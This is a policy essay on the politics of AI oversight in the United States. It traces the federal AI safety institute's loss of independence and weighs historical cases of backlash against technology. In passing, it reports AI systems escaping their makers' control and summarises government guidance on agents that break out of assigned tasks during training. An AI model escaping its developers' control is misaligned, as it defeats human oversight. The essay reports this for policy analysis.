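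AI's part in this is easy to exaggerate. The president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, and PBS NewsHour's *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, while about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Data centres fitted easily into a campaign about the cost of living. But politicians can act on the effect without knowing its size, and a House member who saw colleagues attacked over the 2025 vote has a reason to hesitate before voting for another ban.

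Even some of the industry's allies now want federal rules. Two days after the election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a group funded by technology companies, was asking the Congress that Democrats will control from January to set such standards. The group may want national standards partly to replace stricter state ones.

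### Attacks on a chief executive and a councilman

In spring 2026 a few people turned to violence. A 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and within days two other people shot at Altman's door, according to jasmi.news. Nobody was hurt. About a week earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

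The petrol-bomb suspect had joined a PauseAI group on the chat service Discord, where joining is weak evidence that the group encouraged an attack. He had also written about the risk of human extinction and called AI executives sociopaths. The motives of the people who shot at Altman's door were unclear. Most prominent people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the violence, although reactions on Instagram were less hostile to the attackers. Jasmi.news does not blame safety campaigners but argues that they should have expected inflammatory language to have consequences.

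No good evidence links the attacks to a change in policy. Voters elsewhere still approved almost every limit on data centres in the autumn after the shooting in Indiana, but opposition was already growing before it, so the votes don't show that violence helped. At about the same time, OpenAI published proposals for higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week. The attacks probably did not prompt them, since a company would need more than a few days to write a policy paper, and Jasmi.news treats the proposals as a response to changing politics.

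## What happened to the US AI safety institute between 2023 and 2026

Most Americans tell pollsters they want independent safety standards for AI. But since 2024 the small federal centre that tests AI models has lost much of its independence and stopped publishing its most useful results. Official documents record the changes to its name, mission and budget, but much of the evidence about who gives it orders comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

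### Voluntary from the start

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later, during an AI safety summit in Britain, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards for industry and does not regulate AI.

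Elizabeth Kelly, one of Biden's economic advisers, became the first director in February 2024, and Congress gave the institute $10 million the next month. By December 2024, more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*.

The institute could not make a company hand over a model, and companies did not need anyone's permission to release one. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Late that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested one model from each company and published the results. The companies got advice from people who could consult the government's weapons and hacking experts, and could tell customers that somebody else had checked their models. The arrangement could last only as long as both the companies and the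 president wanted it.

### A new president and a new mission

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as Republicans had promised in their platform. This ended the companies' duty to report their tests. The institute survived because the order had not created it, but Kelly left the next month.

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Some people who wanted stronger oversight were still optimistic. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson asked lawmakers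 to give the centre enough resources and authority.

He was partly right. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. But it also acquired a duty to promote American AI. According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Of the five areas of focus that NIST (2026) listed for the centre in a March presentation, three were about spreading American AI or tracking competition with China, and two were about security. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, but unlike the centre, it had licensing power, which it held over reactors.

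Testing continued under the new name. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in April 2026 it evaluated a newer DeepSeek model. NIST also lists guidance from early 2026 on the statistics of AI tests and on monitoring models after release, and an agreement to help another agency evaluate AI products the government might buy.

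### Two directors and a bigger budget request

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the centre and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. Chris Fall took over.

The same month, the administration asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, reports that an extra $16 million would have raised the total to $27 million. Of the increase, $5 million was for research on the most advanced models and for publishing evaluations of them. The request also included 34 new posts for NIST's AI work. The administration proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by more than half, though much of that cut came from the end of one-off projects.

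The request is good evidence that the administration was not trying to defund the centre. But the money had not arrived by November, when ABC News still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

### The June order and the halt in publishing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

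Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, explained in a letter that the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack (Budd, 2026). Those agencies would also decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Agencies used to secrecy would therefore be responsible for the most sensitive tests, while the centre's mission covers only unclassified evaluations.

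A week after the order, news reports said the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models could do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to several unnamed people familiar with the matter. But members of Congress noticed that the reports were missing and asked about them in August.

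Budd objected on 26 June in his letter to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He argued mainly on grounds of competition, writing that public evaluations help American researchers and companies and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical but wanted the centre to work alongside the agency and publish as much as possible.

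Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

The White House has also kept its testing rules secret. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text by 10 September, CBS News reported. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, the government handed over 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

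### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST revised its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day, and by mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming seems to have changed much less than the first one. NIST still describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, the phrase the Commerce Department used in 2025.

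Trump was also responding to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. In September he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and several signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timetable. In early October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists Jay Clayton, who is the director of national intelligence,
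the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The Force has no budget or legal basis. It can't do the centre's testing, though its members have considerable power in their other jobs.

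### Who supervises the centre?

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report, which Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), cited a White House official. A senior Commerce Department official also told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around the time of the April dismissal.

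In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The evidence that the White House now helps run the centre is fairly strong, although no published order confirms it. A White House official, a Commerce official and two former officials gave journalists consistent accounts, and they probably had different reasons for talking. Some critics fear that officials will alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. That would be a much more serious charge and would need separate evidence.

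### What the centre still publishes

The centre has continued to release some work, although ABC News reported that it had stopped publishing its research. On 17 July, five weeks after the reported instruction, the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model that anyone can download. It found that the model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model released six months earlier, and that the model's safeguards allowed it to help users develop cyberattacks.

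In October NIST's centre and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It gives companies ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break out of their assigned task during training or testing, including notifying the government and sharing information with the public. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to people's ability to do things such as make a weapon. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

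This useful technical work suggests that the centre still has capable staff. The main loss is public evaluation of leading American models, which companies and state governments could have used to check developers' claims.

### The yardstick at three dates

| Part of oversight capacity | Late 2024 | Late 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Small new team with a permanent director | First director gone; staff still able to evaluate advanced models | No permanent director; more departures; three senior officials reportedly due to move to the White House |
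| Access to information | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic; separate legal duty on developers to report tests | Voluntary agreements only | Voluntary agreements; classified hacking tests assigned to other agencies |
| Power to act | None | None | None |
| Freedom to publish | Published joint tests of American models | Published evaluations of Chinese models | Guidance and a Chinese assessment published; reports on leading models reportedly halted |
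| Independence | Part of the Commerce Department, with no law of its own | Same, with a duty to promote American AI | Staff reportedly answer informally to the White House |

The centre had little legal protection to lose. The greatest damage has been to its freedom to publish and its independence, and most of it came in 2026, a year after the centre dropped "safety" from its name. Politicisation describes the change best. The centre has also been partly bypassed if the agencies doing the classified tests make decisions without consulting it, but that is hard to judge because the framework is secret.

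### Five possible causes

The change of party explains early 2025 well, since Republicans had campaigned against Biden's order and Trump revoked it immediately. But it does little to explain why the same administration asked in April 2026 for money to publish evaluations and then reportedly stopped them in June.

National-security secrecy fits the timing of the June instruction much better, since the order setting up classified tests came only a week before the reports of a halt. Secrecy could also be justified, because a detailed account of which attacks a new model can carry out might help criminals before anyone has repaired the vulnerable software. But the centre was still allowed to announce in July that a freely downloadable Chinese model would help people write cyberattacks. Wanting to spare American companies embarrassment, or to make Chinese ones look worse, would explain that difference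 at least as well.

Companies' preference for light rules helps explain why the centre never had the power to make them hand over a model, but it explains the later damage less well. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Budd wrote that leading AI developers trusted its staff. A competent tester without legal powers may suit a large company because it makes the company's safety claims more believable and gives Congress a reason not to create a stricter body. Some companies may be glad that their test results now stay private, but that doesn't show they asked for this.

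The administration's dispute with Anthropic could also have contributed. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June the government restricted two of Anthropic's newest models to American citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about the Chinese model. Anthropic was one of the centre's main partners, so the dispute gave officials a reason to want control over who ran the centre and what it published. But timing alone is weak evidence, and a dispute with one company did not require a halt covering leading models in general.

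Public hostility to AI is the cause with the least evidence behind it. The campaigns against data centres, chatbots and job losses did not ask the government to silence its testers. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, attacked the secrecy of the testing framework, and Carson's group wanted the centre to have more authority. An anti-AI group could have lobbied against the centre in private, but most such groups would have had little to gain. Public anxiety may have mattered indirectly, by giving the White House a reason to show that it was in charge of AI.

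Two causes together probably best explain what happened to the institute. The change of party ended the legal reporting duty and brought the new mission, and the White House did most of the later damage because it wanted to control sensitive information. Government officials made those decisions, and none of them were acting for an anti-AI movement.

### Would a place near the president help?

Some people argue that working closely with the White House might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News. The argument is reasonable. The head of a tiny unit several levels down in the Commerce Department could easily struggle to get a warning to the president, and NIST can't tell the NSA or the Pentagon what to do. A White House adviser could get several agencies to act on a dangerous test result the same day.

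The case for more money is weaker. The administration requested $27 million before most of these changes, and Congress decides whether to provide it. Kratsios's office has a budget of about $8 million and an estimated 33 posts, so it has little to share.

Closeness also has a drawback that more money would not fix, because experts who serve only the president have less reason to stay neutral, as Bimber argued about the Office of Technology Assessment. The centre's staff could gain private influence over decisions while giving the public less reason to trust them. Outsiders could judge this trade-off better if the centre were free to publish its evaluations with the dangerous details removed.

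### The British institute

Britain founded an AI Safety Institute at the same summit in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and leave bias and free speech to others. Four months later, Lutnick renamed the American institute in rather similar terms. The British institute still kept testing American models and publishing research, including a long report in December 2025 on trends across two years of its tests. Removing "safety" from an institute's name therefore need not do much harm.

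The British institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, so it can hire more researchers and carry on more easily when a few leave. It has also had steadier political support. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created it, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it and continued to present it as a national achievement.

Neither the British institute nor the American one is established by law or can force a company to hand over a model, though Congress has been considering bills to establish the American one in law. British ministers may simply have had less reason to interfere. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an embarrassing test result is less of a problem for a British government. A respected institute also gives Britain influence over a technology that is mostly built elsewhere.

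That influence depends on American companies continuing to share their models, which they could stop doing if Washington objected. The two institutes still cooperate for now, and NIST's 2026 news list includes joint work. But if the American centre cannot publish its results on leading American models, people in the United States may have to rely on a foreign government's institute for independent public tests of them.

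## Do anti-AI movements tend to tighten or erode technical oversight?

The American testing centre lost much of its independence, but no anti-AI movement contributed to that loss. A movement that won power could reduce the centre's independence further, or it could give the centre the legal authority it has never had. So far, public suspicion of AI has helped specialists add a little oversight in California and New York, and no movement has dismantled any existing oversight. But the record is short, because most of the politicians who won on the issue in November 2026 have not taken office yet.

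### The case for erosion

Several writers have made parts of this argument. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Hostility to AI gains political power.
2. The people who lead it find bans and punishment easier to sell than testing.
3. The bodies that test AI look like partners of the industry.
4. The movement therefore removes or captures those bodies, or its enemies do.
5. Nothing equivalent replaces them.

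The November elections make it plausible that hostility to AI will gain political power. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. Few voters put AI near the top of their list, so a party that wins on grocery prices could forget about it. But Kennedy's path to the health department suggests that opponents of AI may not need broad voter interest to gain influence. A candidate could win 5 per cent of a primary vote by attacking AI companies, then withdraw and ask for the Commerce Department in return. If given the department, that candidate would control the testing centre.

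#### Why bans are easier to sell

*Artificial Debates*, an essay on AI and populism, argues that radical messages beat moderate ones. A promise to stop AI taking people's jobs will defeat an offer of well-designed retraining, much as "build a wall" defeated managed immigration. Anton Leicht makes a different argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Useful AI rules depend on technical details that keep changing, such as how much computing power a dangerous model needs. A popular movement can't change its demands every year without some members feeling betrayed. He thinks a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be making an unworkable demand.

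Leicht adds that road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths. The risk of an AI catastrophe has no comparable measure, so campaigners have no agreed way to tell whether a new demand works better than the old one. He thinks modest measures such as whistleblower protection do help, but they don't get people to protest.

Even Charlie Harrison, who has joined AI protests, gives advice that leans toward punishing companies. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's study of European protests against genetically modified crops, recommends that AI protesters talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, and name the big technology firms as the culprits. Campaigners against modified crops blamed Monsanto, whereas AI protesters tended to blame an "arms race" or capitalism.

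All this explains why none of the 41 local ballot measures in November dealt with testing, but it doesn't show that people who want a ban will turn against testers. A ban on training powerful models would need inspectors who could tell whether a company was training one in secret. Germany kept its nuclear inspectors after voting to close its reactors. Leaders who promote bans may neglect technical bodies, but they have no strong reason to attack them.

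#### Testers as partners of industry

It is fairly accurate to call the American centre a partner of the industry, since it describes itself as the industry's main point of contact and sees new models only if the companies agree. Suspicion could also spread to the wider field of AI safety research, because fear of dangerous AI was part of the reason OpenAI was founded. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes the researcher Daniel Filan, who compared this to the three biggest oil companies all being created by people worried about climate change.

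British campaigners against genetically modified crops attacked safety research that later helped their case. According to *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, a study of British protests between 1996 and 2016, attacks on crops intensified after the government licensed large field trials to find out whether the crops harmed wildlife. Most of the trials survived, and in 2003 they showed that fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than ordinary fields. These results gave opponents some of their best official evidence.

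The same study suggests a less worrying interpretation. It concludes that protesters destroyed crops mainly when crops were within reach, so they may not have been singling out safety research. A testing laboratory is also a less tempting target than a field of maize, and most people who object to a data centre have probably never heard of the federal testing centre. That obscurity would not protect the testing centre from a minister who wanted a symbolic victory, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed.

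#### Who would do the damage

In the cases studied here, a movement clearly captured a safety body only once, when Kennedy replaced the vaccine advisers. Italy's antinuclear campaigners removed politicians' reason for keeping an agency but did not ask anyone to close it. Elsewhere, industries and presidents with broader aims did most of the harm.

The movement's opponents are therefore the more likely threat to technical oversight, and Leicht explains how a movement could help them. Most people know little about AI safety, so a protest that went badly would shape their view of everyone in the field, including the experts who advise governments. Research on environmental protest finds that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart. Leicht doubts the public could do so with AI safety groups, because the same donors might be funding both.

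Transformer argues for a broader movement but reports an incident that supports Leicht's worry. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. Transformer replies that climate campaigners have spent decades telling the public that everything is at stake, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one might expect. Organised politics may prevent some attacks by giving angry people something else to do.

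The attacks of spring 2026 are a small test of Leicht's fear. Two months after somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, President Trump signed an order for more government testing of advanced models, although much of it was secret. The government evidently still wanted technical experts, regardless of its view of protesters.

#### Would anything take their place?

The United States and Japan replaced discredited nuclear regulators with better ones. Italy took more than six years to set up a permanent body, and the medical societies that now publish vaccine schedules cannot make insurers pay for the vaccines. If the American AI centre closed, the National Security Agency or the British institute might take over its work. But the agency keeps its findings secret, and the British institute depends on American companies to share their models. The government could probably still learn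 what a new model can do, but the public would find it harder.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. Somebody who gave each of the five steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give the whole argument about a 17 per cent chance (0.7^5). That low figure is not very reassuring, because oversight can fail in other ways, as it did in Washington in 2026.

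#### Bostrom's different fear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a public subject, has also worried about excessive fear of AI. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he spoke mostly about existential risk, but he also said it was unlikely but possible that people would become so afraid of AI that they never build it, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on the interview.

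Bostrom worries that a backlash could restrict advanced AI so much that humanity would lose whatever good it might have done, even if every safety body kept its staff and powers. Others worry that a backlash would weaken the bodies that test AI. The two groups can easily seem to agree, but they want different things. Giving a ban an end date would lessen Bostrom's concern, but a testing centre could still lose its staff during a temporary ban, and then nobody would be able to judge whether it was safe to lift it.

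### The case for tightening

The opposite argument is shorter and more familiar:

1. Public concern makes it costly for politicians to do nothing.
2. Without that concern, industry usually gets its way, because hardly anyone else follows the details.
3. Scandals have created or strengthened many regulators, so anger at AI should do the same.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a recurring cycle in which promoters praise a new technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight. It cites cars, television and the internet as examples, but they do not support this pattern equally well. Congress created a safety regulator for cars in 1966 but has never created one for the internet.

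#### The price of doing nothing

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a federal ban on state AI laws is the best recent evidence that public concern can frighten politicians. Leicht accepts this and counts the vote among the few recent victories for AI safety. He thinks public anger swayed senators because they believed it was genuine. If paid organisers had stirred it up, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as artificial, and he fears they will dismiss the next protest that way if wealthy donors build a movement.

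Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in some form, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. McCoy wants campaigners worried about human extinction to ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Leicht expects such an alliance to drop the issue of extinction as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Transformer answers that extinction came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so those campaigning on it have little to lose.

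The November elections support both McCoy and Leicht a little. Organised residents won nearly everywhere, as McCoy would expect. But they won on narrow local grievances, which fits Leicht's recommendation of narrow groups with a real constituency, such as artists, workers or young people. Neither McCoy's coalition nor Leicht's collection of small groups has yet won a law that gives a public body the power to test models.

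In *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Charlie Harrison estimated how much protests changed the likelihood of particular outcomes. He judged that they made Europe's halt on genetically modified crops 30 to 50 percentage points more likely and Germany's nuclear phase-out 10 to 30 points more likely. These are one person's judgements after a few hours' reading on most cases, though he spent 70 to 80 hours on modified crops and surveyed six historians.

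Harrison counted restrictions as successes, so his estimates could all be right without showing how protest affects regulators. He counted the halt in Europe as a success for protest, but during the same dispute governments learned to ignore their own food agency.

#### Quiet and loud politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win when voters pay little attention, because legislators then rely on managers' expertise. In an example from Brookings that fits this argument, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023, but by May 2025, under a friendlier government, he was saying there was no need for it.

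A reader who replied to *Efficacy of AI Activism* objected that earlier protesters never faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians considered so important for national competition. In 2023 *Go Mobilize* estimated that the biotechnology companies of the 1990s had lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying then, and warned that this could change, which it has. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and by April 2026 Leading the Future alone claimed to have raised that much. The money still achieved little in November, which fits Culpepper's view that money matters less once voters are paying attention.

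Public anger can get a law passed, but it seldom lasts long enough for the public to oversee how the law works. Officials write most of a regulator's detailed rules when few people are paying attention. In New York, the governor's amendments weakened the state's AI bill six months after the legislature had passed it.

### The 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 children worldwide.

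In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, required companies to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. A company could start selling its drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the doctor who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept returning it as incomplete, although the company pressed her repeatedly. She still hadn't approved the drug when its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. By then Richardson-Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as part of loosely run trials. The United States had 17 known cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide.

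Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices. By June 1962 other senators had removed most of his reform bill. On 15 July, the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story. In August the Senate passed a strengthened bill 78 to 0, and President Kennedy signed the law on 10 October.

Companies now had to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, and to get consent from most trial patients. The FDA had to approve each drug before sale, so a company could no longer wait for the deadline to pass. The law also gave the agency more information and power by requiring companies to report harmful effects and giving inspectors wider access to factories. Congress spared the industry Kefauver's plan to lower prices by limiting patents.

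The first two steps of the case for tightening describe this history well. Industry had nearly killed the bill in committee, and publicity made it impossible to oppose. But the scandal did not determine what the law contained, because Kefauver's committee had already prepared most of the reforms for other reasons. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old rules, and the new requirement to prove that a drug works would not have revealed that thalidomide injured unborn children.

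That qualifies McGuire's warning that the longer politicians put off AI policy, the more likely they are to react hastily to a crisis with rules that are too weak to protect people yet would ruin American companies. He wants the government to test models before release, as it does with medicines. The law he cites as a model was partly a hurried reaction to a crisis, but it turned out well because someone had spent almost three years preparing for it.

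In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Others replied that the decline had started before 1962. Congress did not take back the FDA's new powers.

The FDA also had a heroine in Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide. She showed the public what a competent, stubborn reviewer could do, so the natural response was to give reviewers more power. An American AI tester who discovered something equally alarming could not block the model and might not be allowed to publish the result, so voters might never learn what the tester had done.

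### The cases side by side

| Case | Target of anger | Was the technology still in use? | Who appointed the body's leaders or advisers | Oversight capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1962 | Manufacturers | Yes | Health secretary | Rose |
| US nuclear power, 1974 | The AEC, as too close to industry | Yes, and growing | President, with Senate consent | Rose |
| US cars, 1974 | The seat-belt interlock | Yes | President, with Senate consent | Mixed |
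| US advertising, 1980 | The FTC, as too strict | Yes | President, with Senate consent | Fell |
| US vaccines, 1986 | Manufacturers and health officials | Yes | Health secretary, with some seats reserved by law | Rose |
| US technology assessment, 1995 | Government in general | Yes | Members of Congress from both parties | Fell |
| Modified crops in Europe, from 1999 | Crops and seed companies | Mostly as imports | EU institutions | Mixed |
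| Modified crops in India, 2010 | One crop and its developers | Cotton only | Environment ministry | Fell |
| Italian nuclear power, 2011 | New reactors | Only closed plants and waste | Government, with a parliamentary veto | Fell |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | All reactors | Until 2023, then closed plants and waste | Federal and state governments | Roughly kept |
| Japanese nuclear power, 2012 | Regulator and operators | Mostly stopped, with restarts planned | Prime minister, with parliament's consent | Rose |
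| US vaccines, 2025 | Expert advisers and mandates | Yes | Health secretary, a leader of the movement | Fell |
| US nuclear power, 2025 | The NRC, as too slow | Yes | President, with Senate consent | Fell |
| US AI testing, 2025–26 | AI companies, not the testers | Yes, and growing | Commerce Department and White House | Fell |

Capacity rose in four cases and fell in seven. A movement against the technology played a large part in at most three of the declines, those in India, Italy and the American vaccine committee. Industry, budget-cutters or presidents were responsible for the other four.

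Whether a backlash strengthens or weakens a regulator depends less on whom people are angry with than on what they are complaining about. Americans were angry with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1980, but nuclear regulation came out stronger and the FTC came out weaker. Critics accused the AEC of being too soft, so the obvious remedy was a tougher body, while the FTC's critics thought it too strict. The complaint is not a reliable guide either, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also accused the federal vaccine advisers of being too close to industry, and that did not lead to stronger oversight.

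All four rises needed a vote in a legislature, but in four of the seven falls, ministers or presidents did most of the damage without one. This is partly because new legal powers usually require a law, while a minister can dismiss experts with a signature or ignore them. Angry politicians can therefore weaken a safety body faster than they can strengthen it.

### What fourteen cases cannot prove

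Historians write about backlashes that changed something. In spring 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts because they believed that 5G signals spread Covid-19, but few people would use this as a case study because the communications regulator carried on much as before. Suppose that out of a hundred backlashes, eighty left the regulator unchanged, eight strengthened it and twelve weakened it. Anyone who studied only the twenty that changed the regulator would wrongly conclude that a backlash always does so.

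The claim that scandals create regulators has the same weakness, because it is based on regulators that exist and leaves out scandals that produced none. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers.

Fourteen cases are also too few to separate the causes. Four yes-or-no factors, such as whether the technology stayed in use and whether reformers needed a new law, can combine in sixteen ways, which is more than the number of cases. Nine of the fourteen are American, and the NRC appears in two of them. Most cases also had several causes at once. Italy's debt crisis and its referendum, for example, both came in 2011, so we cannot observe the effect of either one alone.

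AI is changing faster than the technologies in these other cases. Kefauver's investigation took almost three years, and Italy went without its regulator for more than six. An AI testing team disbanded for that long would return to models very different from the ones it had tested.

The concentration of the AI industry could strengthen or weaken oversight. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a small staff could in principle inspect them all, which no drug or car regulator can do. But if one company refused to cooperate, inspectors would be unable to see a large share of the technology, and one official can decide whether the whole testing programme continues. Harrison found that European protesters benefited from having many national governments to persuade, any of which could ban a crop on its own territory. If a state banned the training of powerful models, the companies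 might just move elsewhere.

### What seems to tip the result

Control over appointments is the best-supported explanation for whether backlash strengthens or weakens a regulator. The parents who campaigned over vaccine injuries in the 1980s needed a law and had to bargain for it, while Robert F. Kennedy Jr. could replace the government's vaccine advisers once he became health secretary. No law protects the leaders of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an anti-AI commerce secretary could replace them just as easily.

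It also helps if companies need the body's approval, as drug makers and electricity companies do. AI companies can release a model in the United States without anyone's permission, so they would lose much less if the testers were discredited. Compulsory testing, as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed, would give AI companies a stake in the testers' reputation.

Preparation matters because nobody controls when public anger will peak. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. *Go Mobilize* traces the surge partly to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved a modified crop. An AI scandal could likewise have little to do with the danger that most needs attention. If a ban on data centres is the only bill ready when it happens, legislators will probably pass it.

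The last condition is harder to observe from outside. The parents who campaigned in the 1980s let independent scientists judge their claims, and some of the judgements went against them. AI campaigners who call for testing would have to accept that testers will sometimes find a model safe enough to release. If they would accept only findings that models are unsafe, a sympathetic minister would have good reason to choose testers who were sure to produce them.

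## What research shows about why agencies survive or end

Political scientists have studied how often and why governments close agencies by listing hundreds of them, including ones few people remember, and recording when each began and ended.

### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) overestimated how long American agencies last. Kaufman compared the agencies inside executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 of the earlier group, about 15 per cent, had gone. This method missed every agency that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. The result seemed to support what most scholars thought at the time, that agencies almost never died.

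*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this bias by following each agency from its founding. It covers 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, from cabinet departments down to large offices, but excludes purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended, which is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62.

### What raises the risk

By 1997, an agency founded in 1950 had existed for 47 years in which it could have ended, while one founded in 1995 had existed for only two. To compare them fairly, researchers estimate a hazard rate, which is the chance that a surviving agency will end in the coming year. If 100 agencies are open in January and four close by December, the hazard rate for that year is 4 per cent.

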